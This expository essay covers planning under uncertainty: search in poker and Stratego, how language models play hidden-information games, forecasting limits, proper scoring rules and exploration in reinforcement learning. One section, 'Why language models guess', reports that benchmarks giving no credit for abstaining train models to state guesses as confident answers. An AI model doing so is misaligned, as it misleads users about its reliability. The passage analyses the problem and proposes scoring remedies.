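A Go program handles a huge game tree by searching some moves ahead and using a learned value for the rest of the game. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors to show why this fails when information is hidden. A win counts double if either player chose scissors, and the equilibrium is to play rock 40 percent of the time, paper 40 percent and scissors 20 percent. Against an opponent who plays this way, all three choices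 are worth zero, so a program that looks one move ahead cannot recover the proportions from their values. The value of a choice in this game depends on how often the player makes it, which is not true in Go.

One solution is to redefine a game's positions so that they contain no private information. Imagine that two players each receive one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. Now suppose that only a referee can see the cards. On each turn, a player announces how often they would take each action with each possible card, which makes 156 probabilities, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the player's actual card. Everyone hears the announcement, so everyone can use Bayes' rule after each action to update the probability that each player holds each card. If players in the original game know each other's policies, the two games are strategically identical, but the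 new one has no private information. Its positions, called public belief states, each consist of the public record and 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold.

Brown and colleagues' program, ReBeL, starts from the current public belief state, builds a tree a few actions deep and runs CFR on it. In each round of CFR, the current policies determine the beliefs at the bottom of the tree. A neural network estimates what each hand is worth under those beliefs, so the values change when the policies do. The averaged results at the top become training data for the network. ReBeL then moves to one of the states at the bottom and repeats the process until the hand ends.

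In a real match the opponent does not reveal its policy, so ReBeL picks a random round of CFR and assumes that both players are following the policies from that round. Brown and colleagues prove that, with an accurate network, this produces approximately equilibrium play on average in two-player zero-sum games. ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a leading human specialist, by 16.5 big blinds per 100 hands over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 6.9. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) puts a strong professional's usual win rate at about 5 big blinds per 100 hands.

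### From six-player poker to Stratego

Four systems mark the progress from poker to games with far more hidden information.

| System | Game | Result against people | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluribus (2019) | Six-player no-limit hold'em | Won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals | Eight days on one 64-core server, about $150 of cloud computing |
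| AlphaStar (2019) | StarCraft II | Ranked above 99.8 percent of ranked human players | 971,000 human games, then 44 days on 32 specialised chips per agent |
| DeepNash (2022) | Stratego | Won 42 of 50 ranked online games | About five billion games, millions of dollars of computing |
| Ataraxos (2025) | Stratego | 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws against Pim Niemeijer | 163 million games, a few thousand dollars |

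Pluribus could not rely on the guarantee that an equilibrium gives in two-player games, because when six players each follow a policy from a different equilibrium, the combination may not be an equilibrium. Pluribus computed a rough policy in advance and searched ahead during play. Brown and colleagues describe how it let every player choose among several policies for the rest of the hand at the bottom of its search tree, so its plan did not depend on opponents continuing in one particular way.

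StarCraft II is a real-time war game in which players see only the areas near their own units and buildings. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned first by imitating people and then by playing in a league of agents, some of which trained only to find weaknesses in the others. Keeping old opponents in the league made AlphaStar less likely to forget how to beat them as it learned to beat new ones.

Some commentators concluded too early from AlphaStar that partial observability would not be a problem. AlphaStar was not reliably better than the best people, and a StarCraft player can uncover much of what is hidden by sending a low-value unit to scout. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces. The opponent learns a piece's type for certain only when it fights, and at least one side loses a piece in each fight. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky et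 al., 2025) counts more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in hold'em. That is too many for a public belief state to list a probability for each one, as it can for poker hands.

DeepMind's DeepNash learned to play Stratego without using search. Its training penalized it for straying from a reference policy, which stopped it from cycling between strategies, and repeatedly updated that reference. With this method, it reached the all-time top three on a Stratego website, but the best human players remained stronger.

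Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos to sample possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces instead of listing them. Early in training, it makes large changes to its policy while a strong penalty keeps its play close to random. The changes and the penalty then shrink together, so that it can improve without becoming predictable. A second network learns from the training games to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move in a match, Ataraxos draws possible arrangements from this network, plays out 1,000 continuations up to 40 moves deep, and uses the average results to adjust its policy for that move. It then samples its move from the adjusted policy. Choosing a move this way takes little more than a second.

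Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, played his 20 games over three weeks. Sokota and colleagues paid him extra for each win or draw and told him that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play, so he had time and a reason to look for weaknesses. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship. Other programs have had similar success. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their pieces can reach. Obscuro, the program in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025), beat the top-ranked player by 16 games to 4. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Straka, Lisý and Schmid spent seven days training an agent for a real-time strategy game on four graphics processors. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

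The claim about AlphaStar is now much closer to the truth for games like these, but they all have fixed, known rules and allow unlimited practice. At half an hour each, Ataraxos's 163 million practice games would take about 9,300 years to play one after another. The simulator also tracks every hidden piece, so it can give the belief network the correct locations for every position. A negotiator, by contrast, may never find out what the other side would have accepted. Sokota and colleagues limit their conclusion to problems for which people can build fast, accurate simulators.

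### How general language models play

Language models play these games without first practising millions of rounds. Provost and colleagues had 14 of them, with no tools or special training, play 5,000 hands each of two-player hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a specialised program that plays close to equilibrium. The best model, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-4 lost 136, about twice as much as an agent that folded whenever it could.

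Some of the errors had nothing to do with hidden information. GPT-5.3 misread about 2 percent of its own hands, usually by confusing two cards of the same suit with two of different suits. But its betting also revealed too much about its cards. When an opponent opened with a raise, it raised again only with its very best hands and called with almost all the rest, so a second raise showed that its hand was strong, as Ann's bets would if she never bluffed. GTO Wizard AI does not adjust to its opponents, so a player who did could probably win more from these models.

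One explanation, from *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, is that public writing about poker teaches a model the vocabulary and rules of thumb, but not the equilibrium frequencies. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* also found a gap between models' reasoning and their actions. Li and colleagues narrowed the gap without any training. Their software identified the type of situation and gave the model only the relevant advice from a library. This cut GPT-5.5's losses against GTO Wizard AI from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands, but expert players had to write the library specifically for poker.

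Language models were also predictable in Liar's Poker, where players bid on how often a digit occurs among everyone's hidden digits. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a specially trained agent won 55 percent of 1,000 hands against OpenAI's o3 in a small version of the game. The language models calculated the odds, bid without randomising and generally assumed nobody was bluffing.

A random-number generator would let a model mix its actions, but the model would still need to know how often to bluff. A model that can write and run programs could use CFR to work this out, at least in a small game. It would need a complete list of what the opponent might hold and what every outcome is worth. This information is available in poker but not in most negotiations.

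## Choosing actions when outcomes are unpredictable

Few decisions outside games come with a complete list of possible outcomes. Suppose a farmer can harvest her wheat today or let it ripen for another week and risk rain spoiling it. She cannot be sure how waiting will turn out, for four reasons.

Two of them are chance and ignorance, which the coins illustrated. Rain in any one week is partly luck, and if she is new to the district, she may not know how often it falls. The atmosphere also magnifies small errors, so a forecast that starts from slightly wrong measurements eventually becomes useless, however well the forecaster knows the physics. And something may happen that she never thought of, such as her buyer going bankrupt.

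### Expected utility

Suppose harvesting today brings in a certain £60,000. Waiting brings in £100,000 if the week stays dry and £20,000 if it rains. If the chance of rain is 45 percent, waiting earns on average

0.55 × £100,000 + 0.45 × £20,000 = £64,000

so a farmer who cares only about average income should wait. She should harvest today if the chance of rain is above 50 percent.

Most people also care about how bad the bad outcome is. Economists represent this with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the person choosing values it. If the farmer's utility is the square root of her income in thousands, harvesting today is worth √60, or 7.75. Waiting is worth 0.55 × √100 + 0.45 × √20, or 7.51, so by this measure she should harvest today. She would value a guaranteed £56,400 as much as the gamble. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that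 anyone whose choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the average of some utility function. Their theorem assumes the probabilities are known, and much of the practical difficulty is in estimating them.

### Search trees with chance in them

In a Go program's search tree, every branching point is a player's choice. To plan for dice or weather, a program adds chance nodes, which are branching points where chance determines the outcome. The basic method, expectimax, works backwards from the ends of the tree. It assigns each of the agent's choices the highest value among its branches, and each chance node the average value of its branches, weighted by probability.

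Suppose the farmer can put off her decision until tomorrow, when a new forecast will put the chance of rain at either 90 percent or zero, with equal probability. At 90 percent she would harvest for £60,000, because waiting would then be worth only £28,000. At zero she would wait for £100,000. The chance node averages these to £80,000, compared with £64,000 if she has to decide today. A planner that kept only the most likely outcome would assume a dry week and assign no value to the forecast.

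A program that learns its model from experience can make a subtler mistake, crediting an action with a result that depended on what the person acting had already seen. Imagine a log of commuters who look at the sky each morning and then either cycle or take the bus. The cyclists mostly stayed dry because they cycled when the sky looked clear. A model that predicts results from actions alone will conclude that people who decide the night before to cycle will stay dry too. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) identifies this flaw in MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a deterministic model of a game and uses it to search through possible moves. MuZero still did surprisingly well in random environments, partly because its search favored moves it had learned to prefer and so avoided some of the misleading branches.

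Stochastic MuZero accounts for chance by splitting each step of its model in two. In the puzzle game 2048, the player slides numbered tiles across a four-by-four grid, and then a new tile, either a 2 or a 4, appears in a random empty square. The slide has one certain result, called an afterstate. If it leaves six empty squares, there are 12 possible next positions. The program learns to predict the afterstate, the probabilities of the chance outcomes and the position each one produces, as *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes. Its search tree then alternates between decisions and chance outcomes. Stochastic MuZero averaged about 510,000 points at 2048 without a perfect simulator to plan with, a result that *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) calls comparable to other learning algorithms.

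Chance nodes widen the search tree, so a program cannot look as far ahead in the same computing time. In backgammon, two dice can produce 21 different rolls, each with its own set of legal moves. Stochastic MuZero saves time by sampling outcomes instead of trying them all, but sampling can miss rare disasters. A hundred samples will miss a one-in-a-thousand outcome about nine times in ten.

### How far ahead forecasts can reach

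In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting points lead to very different futures. Suppose a forecast starts with an error of size δ, and the error grows exponentially at a rate λ, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. After time t the error is δe^(λt). If the forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, it lasts until δe^(λT) = Δ, which gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Because of the logarithm, even large gains in measurement accuracy extend the forecast only modestly. If errors double every two days, λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day, and measurements ten times as accurate extend the forecast by (ln 10)/0.35, or about 6.6 days. Extending it by another 6.6 days would require measurements a hundred times as accurate as the original ones.

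Even this is optimistic for the atmosphere, because small errors grow faster than large ones. A slight error in a thundercloud can double within hours and then spread to larger weather systems. If each further tenfold improvement in measurement added only half as many days as the one before, the gains would be 6.6, 3.3 and 1.7 days and so on, and better instruments could never add more than about 13.3 days in total. Meteorologists usually put the limit for forecasting the weather on a particular day at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace that figure to a 1966 report that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. More recent simulations suggest a limit of about 17 days at middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

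Neural networks trained on some 40 years of reconstructed weather now forecast better than the best physics-based models on most measures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put one into regular service in February 2025 and added an ensemble version, which produces many possible forecasts, that July. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that the learned models' errors are typically 5 to 15 percent smaller than those of the physics-based system. For rain and snow, the improvement amounts to half a day to a day of extra warning. The learned models also predict the positions of tropical cyclones much better, but they tend to underestimate the storms' strength.

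These gains do not disprove the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim challenged it directly with GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind. For 732 start times in 2020, they adjusted the starting conditions until GraphCast's forecast matched the weather that followed. This cut the error at ten days by 86 percent. In a smaller set of longer runs, forecasts of the main pressure patterns kept practical skill for 27.5 days. The method cannot be used for real forecasting because it requires knowing the outcome in advance. The adjustments also partly compensate for GraphCast's faults, since the same starting conditions improved the forecasts of another model, Pangu-Weather, by at most 21 percent.

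Learned weather models may also be unreliable for measuring how far ahead the weather can be predicted. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that these models lack the explosive growth of tiny errors seen in physics-based models. One network, trained to run backwards, even predicted the weather up to 6.5 days into the past, which should be practically impossible because friction and mixing erase information.

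Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to training data that leaves out small, fast processes. In a simplified chaotic system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast those variables about seven times more accurately than networks trained on the full data, and their errors grew at about an eighth of the true rate. In the formula, dividing λ by eight multiplies T by eight. These networks learn the average effect of the fast processes without tracking each one. Versions of Pangu-Weather show the same pattern. The version that steps forward 24 hours at a time stays useful for 9.3 days, and the one-hour version for only 2.0. But the one-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps, each with its own error, so the simplified system is clearer evidence.

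The missing error growth matters to anyone who relies on a model's estimate of its own uncertainty. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) ran four models built to produce realistic ranges of outcomes in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*. The models' forecasts spread apart at about the right rate at large scales, but they struggled to reproduce the rapid early spread at small scales.

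### Judging a forecaster

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of the days they give a 30 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. A calibrated forecast may still not be useful. If it rains in 45 percent of harvest weeks, someone who says "45 percent" every year is perfectly calibrated, but the farmer learns nothing new. A forecaster who says 90 percent in half the years and zero in the others can be equally well calibrated, and raises the farmer's average income from £64,000 to £80,000.

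Proper scoring rules reward both qualities. The best known is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. If the true probability is q, the expected score for reporting p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The other term is smallest when p equals q, so a forecaster does best on average by reporting the probability it believes. In the example, the constant forecaster scores about 0.25 on average, and the more informative forecaster scores 0.045.

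*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that a forecaster who separates likely events from unlikely ones can still score well while being overconfident. This would hurt the farmer if the forecaster said 55 percent when the real chance was 45, because she would harvest a week early.

### Language models against expert forecasters

In ForecastBench, language models and people estimate the probabilities of events that have not happened yet, so the models cannot have read the answers. The human standard is a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported an early comparison in which GPT-4.5, then the best model, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better).

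By July 2026 several AI systems had caught up with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. It ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on prediction-market questions, many of which concern one-off events. On questions generated from economic, financial and other data series, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

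However, the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty but admits that this becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* compares the result to a race that one side left two years ago. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. The statistical test also doesn't establish equal accuracy. For Cassi's system, the p-value of 0.41 means only that the data are compatible with it.

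Another problem with the market questions is that forecasters see the current market price, so a system can do well by copying it. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or machine, had beaten that price by more than luck could explain. *FutureEval spring results* describes a live contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, where 173 bots answered questions about early 2026. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions and beat the best bots. Language models now forecast almost as well as experts, but nobody has shown that they forecast better.

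### Why language models guess

Models that can forecast this well still state falsehoods confidently. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that errors begin when a model learns to imitate text, even if the text contains no mistakes. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Alan Turing estimated the chance that the next item in a sample will be new as the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. Kalai and colleagues use this estimate to show that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only to imitate that text should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

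A model could learn later to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, even a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for that response. Developers who train their models to do well on such tests also train them to present guesses as answers.

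Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence c then expects

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only when c is greater than t. With a threshold of 75 percent, for example, a wrong answer costs 3 points. The remedy depends on models having some idea of how likely they are to be right, and there is evidence that they do. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Scoring is not the only culprit, though. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones.

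The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses hard factual questions to measure how often AI models guess. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. In autumn 2026 the rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. On an older set of questions, OpenAI had cut the rate from 92 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent with GPT-6 Astra, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September.

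Models that know more are not necessarily better at declining to answer when they don't know. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79 percent, and a net score of 67. The net score deducts a point for each wrong answer, so the model must have answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly. That is about 57 percent of the questions it did not get right, which is its hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, had a rate of 8 percent. But the rate can be unfair to a model that knows a lot. A model that answered every question and was right 95 percent of the time, as it expected to be, would have a rate of 100 percent. The net score is a better guide for a user who thinks a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) gave avoiding hallucination 5 percent of the weight in its main index and accuracy on the same questions 10 percent,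 so developers now have at least a small incentive to discourage guessing.

### Events too rare to have happened yet

Calibration is harder to check for rare disasters than for rain. Suppose a warehouse robot has completed n jobs without an accident. If its accident rate is p per job and the jobs are independent, the probability of this record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. This result, called the rule of three, means that after n trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence.

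After 1,000 clean jobs, the robot's accident rate could therefore be 0.3 percent. If each job earns £1 and an accident costs £500, the robot would lose an average of 50 pence per job at that rate, but make 50 pence at a rate of 0.1 percent. The owner cannot tell from a thousand successes which rate is true. Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. Few operators besides driverless-car companies such as Waymo can come close to testing on that scale. The trials must also resemble future use, and a software update may make the old record irrelevant.

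A model of how events come about can allow for outcomes that have not happened before. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) points out that a forecast made only by counting past temperatures gives zero probability to any temperature above the record. Earlier research found that learned weather models also underestimated record-breaking heat, apparently because they could not go beyond their training data. But those models gave a single forecast, which training had pushed towards the average of the possible outcomes. If the record is 42 degrees and tomorrow will be either 36 or 44, a model that predicts the average will forecast 40 and miss the possible new record.

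Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned models that produce many possible outcomes on the weather records broken on land in 2022. The models beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for heat and cold at almost every margin beyond the old record and every lead time from two to ten days. Their advantage was weaker for extreme winds. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found the same advantage for record heat in every region they considered, and weather station readings confirmed it. These models can therefore give sensible probabilities to temperatures that a place has never had, although the physics of heat has not changed.

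### Preparing for the worse cases

When probabilities are doubtful or a bad outcome would be unacceptable, an agent can maximise something other than the average outcome. The table shows the farmer's choice under four objectives. Harvesting today always brings in £60,000, so she waits only if waiting is worth more than that.

| Objective | What waiting is worth | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average income, with a 45% chance of rain | £64,000 | Wait |
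| Average utility, using the square root | As good as a certain £56,400 | Harvest |
| Average income over the worst tenth of cases | £20,000 | Harvest |
| Lowest average income if the chance of rain could be anything from 30% to 60% | £52,000 | Harvest |

Finance specialists call the third objective conditional value at risk. The last is a robust objective because it guards against mistakes in the probabilities. Many people behave as if they used it. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think fewer than 30 balls are black. Yet they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think more than 30 are black. No single estimate of the number of black balls explains both choices,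 but people would make both if they judged each bet by the mixture that gives it the lowest chance of winning.

Harvesting early is safer, but it costs the farmer £4,000 a year on average if the chance of rain really is 45 percent, and £16,000 if it is 30 percent. A farm with savings can bear the bad years and should probably wait, but a farm that one bad harvest would bankrupt can't rely on the average, because it would not be in business to earn back the loss.

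Planning for the worst case underestimates the chance of success more severely as tasks get longer. Suppose a robot must complete 50 steps, and each succeeds with a probability somewhere between 95 and 99 percent. If the true probability is 97 percent for every step, the robot completes the whole task 22 percent of the time. A planner that assumes 95 percent for every step estimates only 8 percent and may not attempt the task. Better data would narrow the range, and a later section considers how an agent can deliberately collect it.

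### Possibilities nobody listed

All these objectives require a list of what might happen. The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that business people often face uncertainty that no one can measure as a probability. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the strongest reply in 1954, when he proved that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if they had a probability for every possible state of the world. On this view, a farmer who refuses to name a probability still has to harvest or wait, and her choice shows roughly what she believes.

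But Savage's proof assumes that she knows all the possible states and what each action would lead to in each of them. Savage himself thought the theory suited only "small worlds", in which people can think through the consequences before they act. A common answer is to add "something else" to the list of states and give it a probability, which Turing's estimate can supply. If the district's records explain 200 lost harvests, and 10 of them had a cause that appears only once, the chance that the next loss will have a new cause is about 5 percent, as long as future losses arise in the same way as past ones.

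The farmer also needs to know how "something else" would affect each of her options, which is harder than estimating its probability. If it is a new crop disease, she should harvest today, but if it is a fire in the grain store, the wheat is safer in the field. A 5 percent chance of an unknown event gives her no reason to prefer harvesting today or waiting, but it is a reason to keep some money in reserve, and perhaps to harvest only half the fields today.

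## Learning unknown rules by acting

The farmer's weather records grow every year whatever she does, but a robot can learn how often its gripper slips on wet glass only by picking up wet glasses. Its actions therefore determine what evidence it gets, and it breaks some glasses in the process. Exploitation means using what an agent already knows, and exploration means acting to learn more. An agent with limited time has to give up some of one to do more of the other.

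### What a trial is worth

Suppose a machine has two levers, each of which pays either 1 or nothing. Lever A pays half the time. Nobody has tried lever B, and the agent considers every payment rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. The expected payment from B is therefore also 0.5, so an agent with a single pull has no reason to prefer either lever.

With two pulls it should start with B. Pulling A twice earns 1.0 on average. Trying B first earns 0.5 on that pull and also changes the agent's belief, by the same rule as for the bent coin. If B pays, its expected rate rises to 2/3 and the agent pulls it again. If B pays nothing, its expected rate falls to 1/3 and the agent switches to A. The total is

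0.5 + ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 0.5 ≈ 1.083

so the information is worth 0.083. All of that value comes from the freedom to switch, since an agent that had to pull B twice would earn only 1.0.

The information is worth more when the agent has longer to use it. With two pulls, B is the better first choice as long as A pays less than about 0.56. This break-even value is 0.59 with three pulls and about 0.70 with endless pulls and a discount factor of 0.9. John Gittins proved in the 1970s that, if the discount factor is constant and the levers do not affect one another, the agent can play optimally by calculating the break-even value for each lever separately and always pulling the lever with the highest. Problems of this kind are called multi-armed bandits, after the slot machine's nickname.

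### Beliefs as part of the state

Outside a slot machine, actions also change the state, and the agent must learn where each action leads. The Bayes-adaptive MDP handles this by adding the agent's belief about the dynamics, b, to the state s. The best achievable value then satisfies

V(s, b) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, b, a) V(s′, b′)]

Here P is the average of the transition probabilities over all the dynamics the agent considers possible, and b′ is the agent's belief after it uses Bayes' rule to update on the move from s to s′. In the lever problem, s never changes, and b is in effect a count of payments and blanks. As in a POMDP, information needs no separate reward, because an action from which the agent learns something leads to a better-informed b′, and the agent can use that belief to get more reward. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*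 (2012) explains that a policy that solves this enlarged problem is the best possible for an agent with that prior.

The enlarged problem is too big to solve exactly. With 10 states and 4 actions, each step has 40 possible combinations of action and next state, so ten steps have about 10¹⁶ possible histories. *Learning is planning* (2012) adds that even guaranteeing a nearly optimal choice is intractable. The methods in both papers therefore search only a sample of possible futures.

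### Optimism and random draws

The simplest shortcut is to try every action once and then always choose the one with the best average so far. Suppose one of five levers pays 60 percent of the time and the others pay 40 percent. If the best lever pays nothing on its first trial and any other lever pays, the best lever's average stays at zero and the agent never tries it again. This happens in about 35 percent of runs, however long they last.

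Optimistic methods avoid this trap by assuming that actions they have rarely tried may be better than their results so far. For levers, the UCB1 rule adds a bonus of √(2 ln t / n) to each lever's average, where t is the total number of pulls and n is the number of pulls of that lever. After 100 pulls, a lever that has averaged 0.6 over 50 trials scores 1.03, and one that has averaged 0.4 over just 5 trials scores 1.76. The agent therefore tries the second lever again. Its bonus shrinks as it is pulled more, so if the lever is poor, its score soon drops.

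R-max, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, extends optimism to environments with many states:

1. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state, and treats a pair as known once the count reaches a set number.
2. It builds a model that uses the observed results for known pairs and pretends that every unknown pair leads to the highest possible reward forever.
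3. It follows the best plan in that model until another pair becomes known, and then plans again.

The plan either earns close to the best possible reward or soon takes the agent to something it has not yet learned.

*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) presents UCRL2, an algorithm that replaces the sharp line between known and unknown with ranges of statistically plausible rewards and transition probabilities. Like the learning method for weakly revealing POMDPs, it acts on the most favourable model that the data allow. It recalculates the ranges when the number of times the agent has tried some action in some state has doubled.

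Posterior sampling replaces optimism with a random draw. The agent draws one possible set of dynamics from its belief, acts as if it were true, and updates the belief with what happens. After one payment from lever B, the agent pulls B 75 percent of the time, because that is how often a rate drawn from its belief exceeds 0.5. In an environment with many states, the agent should keep each draw for a while. Otherwise it might set off for one end of a building and turn round at the next step.

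William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling in 1933 as a way to choose between treatments. *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (Sellke and Valiant, 2026) settled a basic open question about it by proving that it chooses a wrong lever at most twice as often, on average, as any other policy. An early version of GPT-5.6 found the proof. The result requires independent levers that change only when the agent pulls them, so it does not cover an agent moving through a building.

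### How long learning can take

UCRL2 comes with a guarantee that does cover such an agent. The guarantee concerns regret, the difference between what the best policy would have earned on average and what the learner earned. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the regret after T steps is at most

34 × D × S × √(A × T × ln(T/δ))

S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. D, the diameter, is the average number of steps the best route takes from one state to the other, for the two states that are furthest apart. Because regret grows with √T rather than T, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

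The average loss per step may shrink very slowly. For a flat with 100 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 20, Jaksch and colleagues' formula guarantees an average loss below 0.1 per step, with 95 percent confidence, only after about 130 trillion steps. In practice the agent would normally learn much faster, because the bound covers even the worst environment of that size. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) tightened the bound for environments in which each action has few possible results. If every action in the flat leads to one of at most two states, the bound's main term is about 32 times smaller.

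None of these improvements makes the guarantee useful for a world described in detail. A hundred yes-or-no facts, such as whether each door is open, allow about 10³⁰ states. With that many states, the original bound gives no useful limit on regret until the agent has taken more than 10⁶³ steps. An agent taking a billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have taken about 4 × 10²⁶. A better algorithm cannot avoid the dependence on the number of states, because Jaksch and colleagues also proved that in some environments every learner's regret is at least 0.015 × √(D × S × A × T), once T is at least D × S × A.

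These figures assume that an agent learns nothing about one state from visiting another. Real environments are much more regular. A robot that has opened three kitchen cupboards can predict fairly well how the fourth will open, and a language model may already have read about cupboards. An agent in the real world therefore has to generalise, but the guarantee no longer holds when it does.

### Rewards that random actions never find

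Many learning programs explore by occasionally acting at random. This works when rewards are common but can fail when they are rare. Imagthe case of a corridor of 20 rooms with two buttons in each, where one button opens the way to the next room, the other sends the agent back to the start, and the only reward is at the end. A random sequence of 20 presses reaches the reward with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. With 40 rooms, the chance is about one in a trillion.

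The agent can tell how far along the corridor it is, as with the combination lock that clicks. An optimistic agent that remembers which buttons sent it back therefore needs at most 21 attempts.

Developers face the same difficulty when they train language models to reason. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), training usually rewards only the final answer, although an early mistake can spoil every step after it. Basic training methods explore by sampling the model's words at random, so a model that never finds a correct solution has nothing to learn from. The survey describes two remedies that also appear in older work on games: extra rewards for novelty, and searches that return to promising partial solutions.

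An agent can't keep a count for every state when the states are camera images, because no two images are quite the same. Curiosity methods instead train a network to predict what the agent will see next and add a bonus when the prediction is wrong. Familiar places become predictable and no longer produce a bonus, so the agent moves on.

This fails if something in the environment stays unpredictable, like the tosses of a fair coin. An agent that finds a television showing random channels can collect the bonus forever by watching it. One fix is to reward the agent for improving its predictions, so the television stops earning it a bonus once its predictions stop improving. Another is to train several networks to make the same predictions and reward the agent for visiting places where they disagree. With enough data, the networks all predict the same average for random noise, but they still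 disagree about places the agent has rarely seen.

Curiosity bonuses also wear off. If an agent leaves a promising corridor halfway through to explore another, it may have used up the bonus for the first half and have no incentive to go back. Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber introduced in 2019, keeps a list of the distinct places the agent has reached. It picks one, returns there by restoring a saved state of the game, explores at random from that point, and adds any new places to the list. In the corridor, if it always returns to the furthest room, it needs about 40 random presses on average. Go-Explore averaged more than 40,000 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which DeepMind's first deep-learning agent had scored zero.

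A robot in a kitchen cannot restore a saved state, so it would have to learn how to get back to each place. Go-Explore also depends on what counts as a distinct place. It may overlook the view with the key if it merges views too readily, but if it separates them too finely, a flickering light will fill the list with places that have no important differences.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Some mistakes cannot be undone, such as smashing a glass, and some end the task altogether. The regret bound guarantees nothing in these cases. If the agent can reach a state from which it can never return, the diameter D is infinite, which makes the bound infinite too. Jaksch and colleagues consider a finite diameter necessary for any interesting guarantee of this kind.

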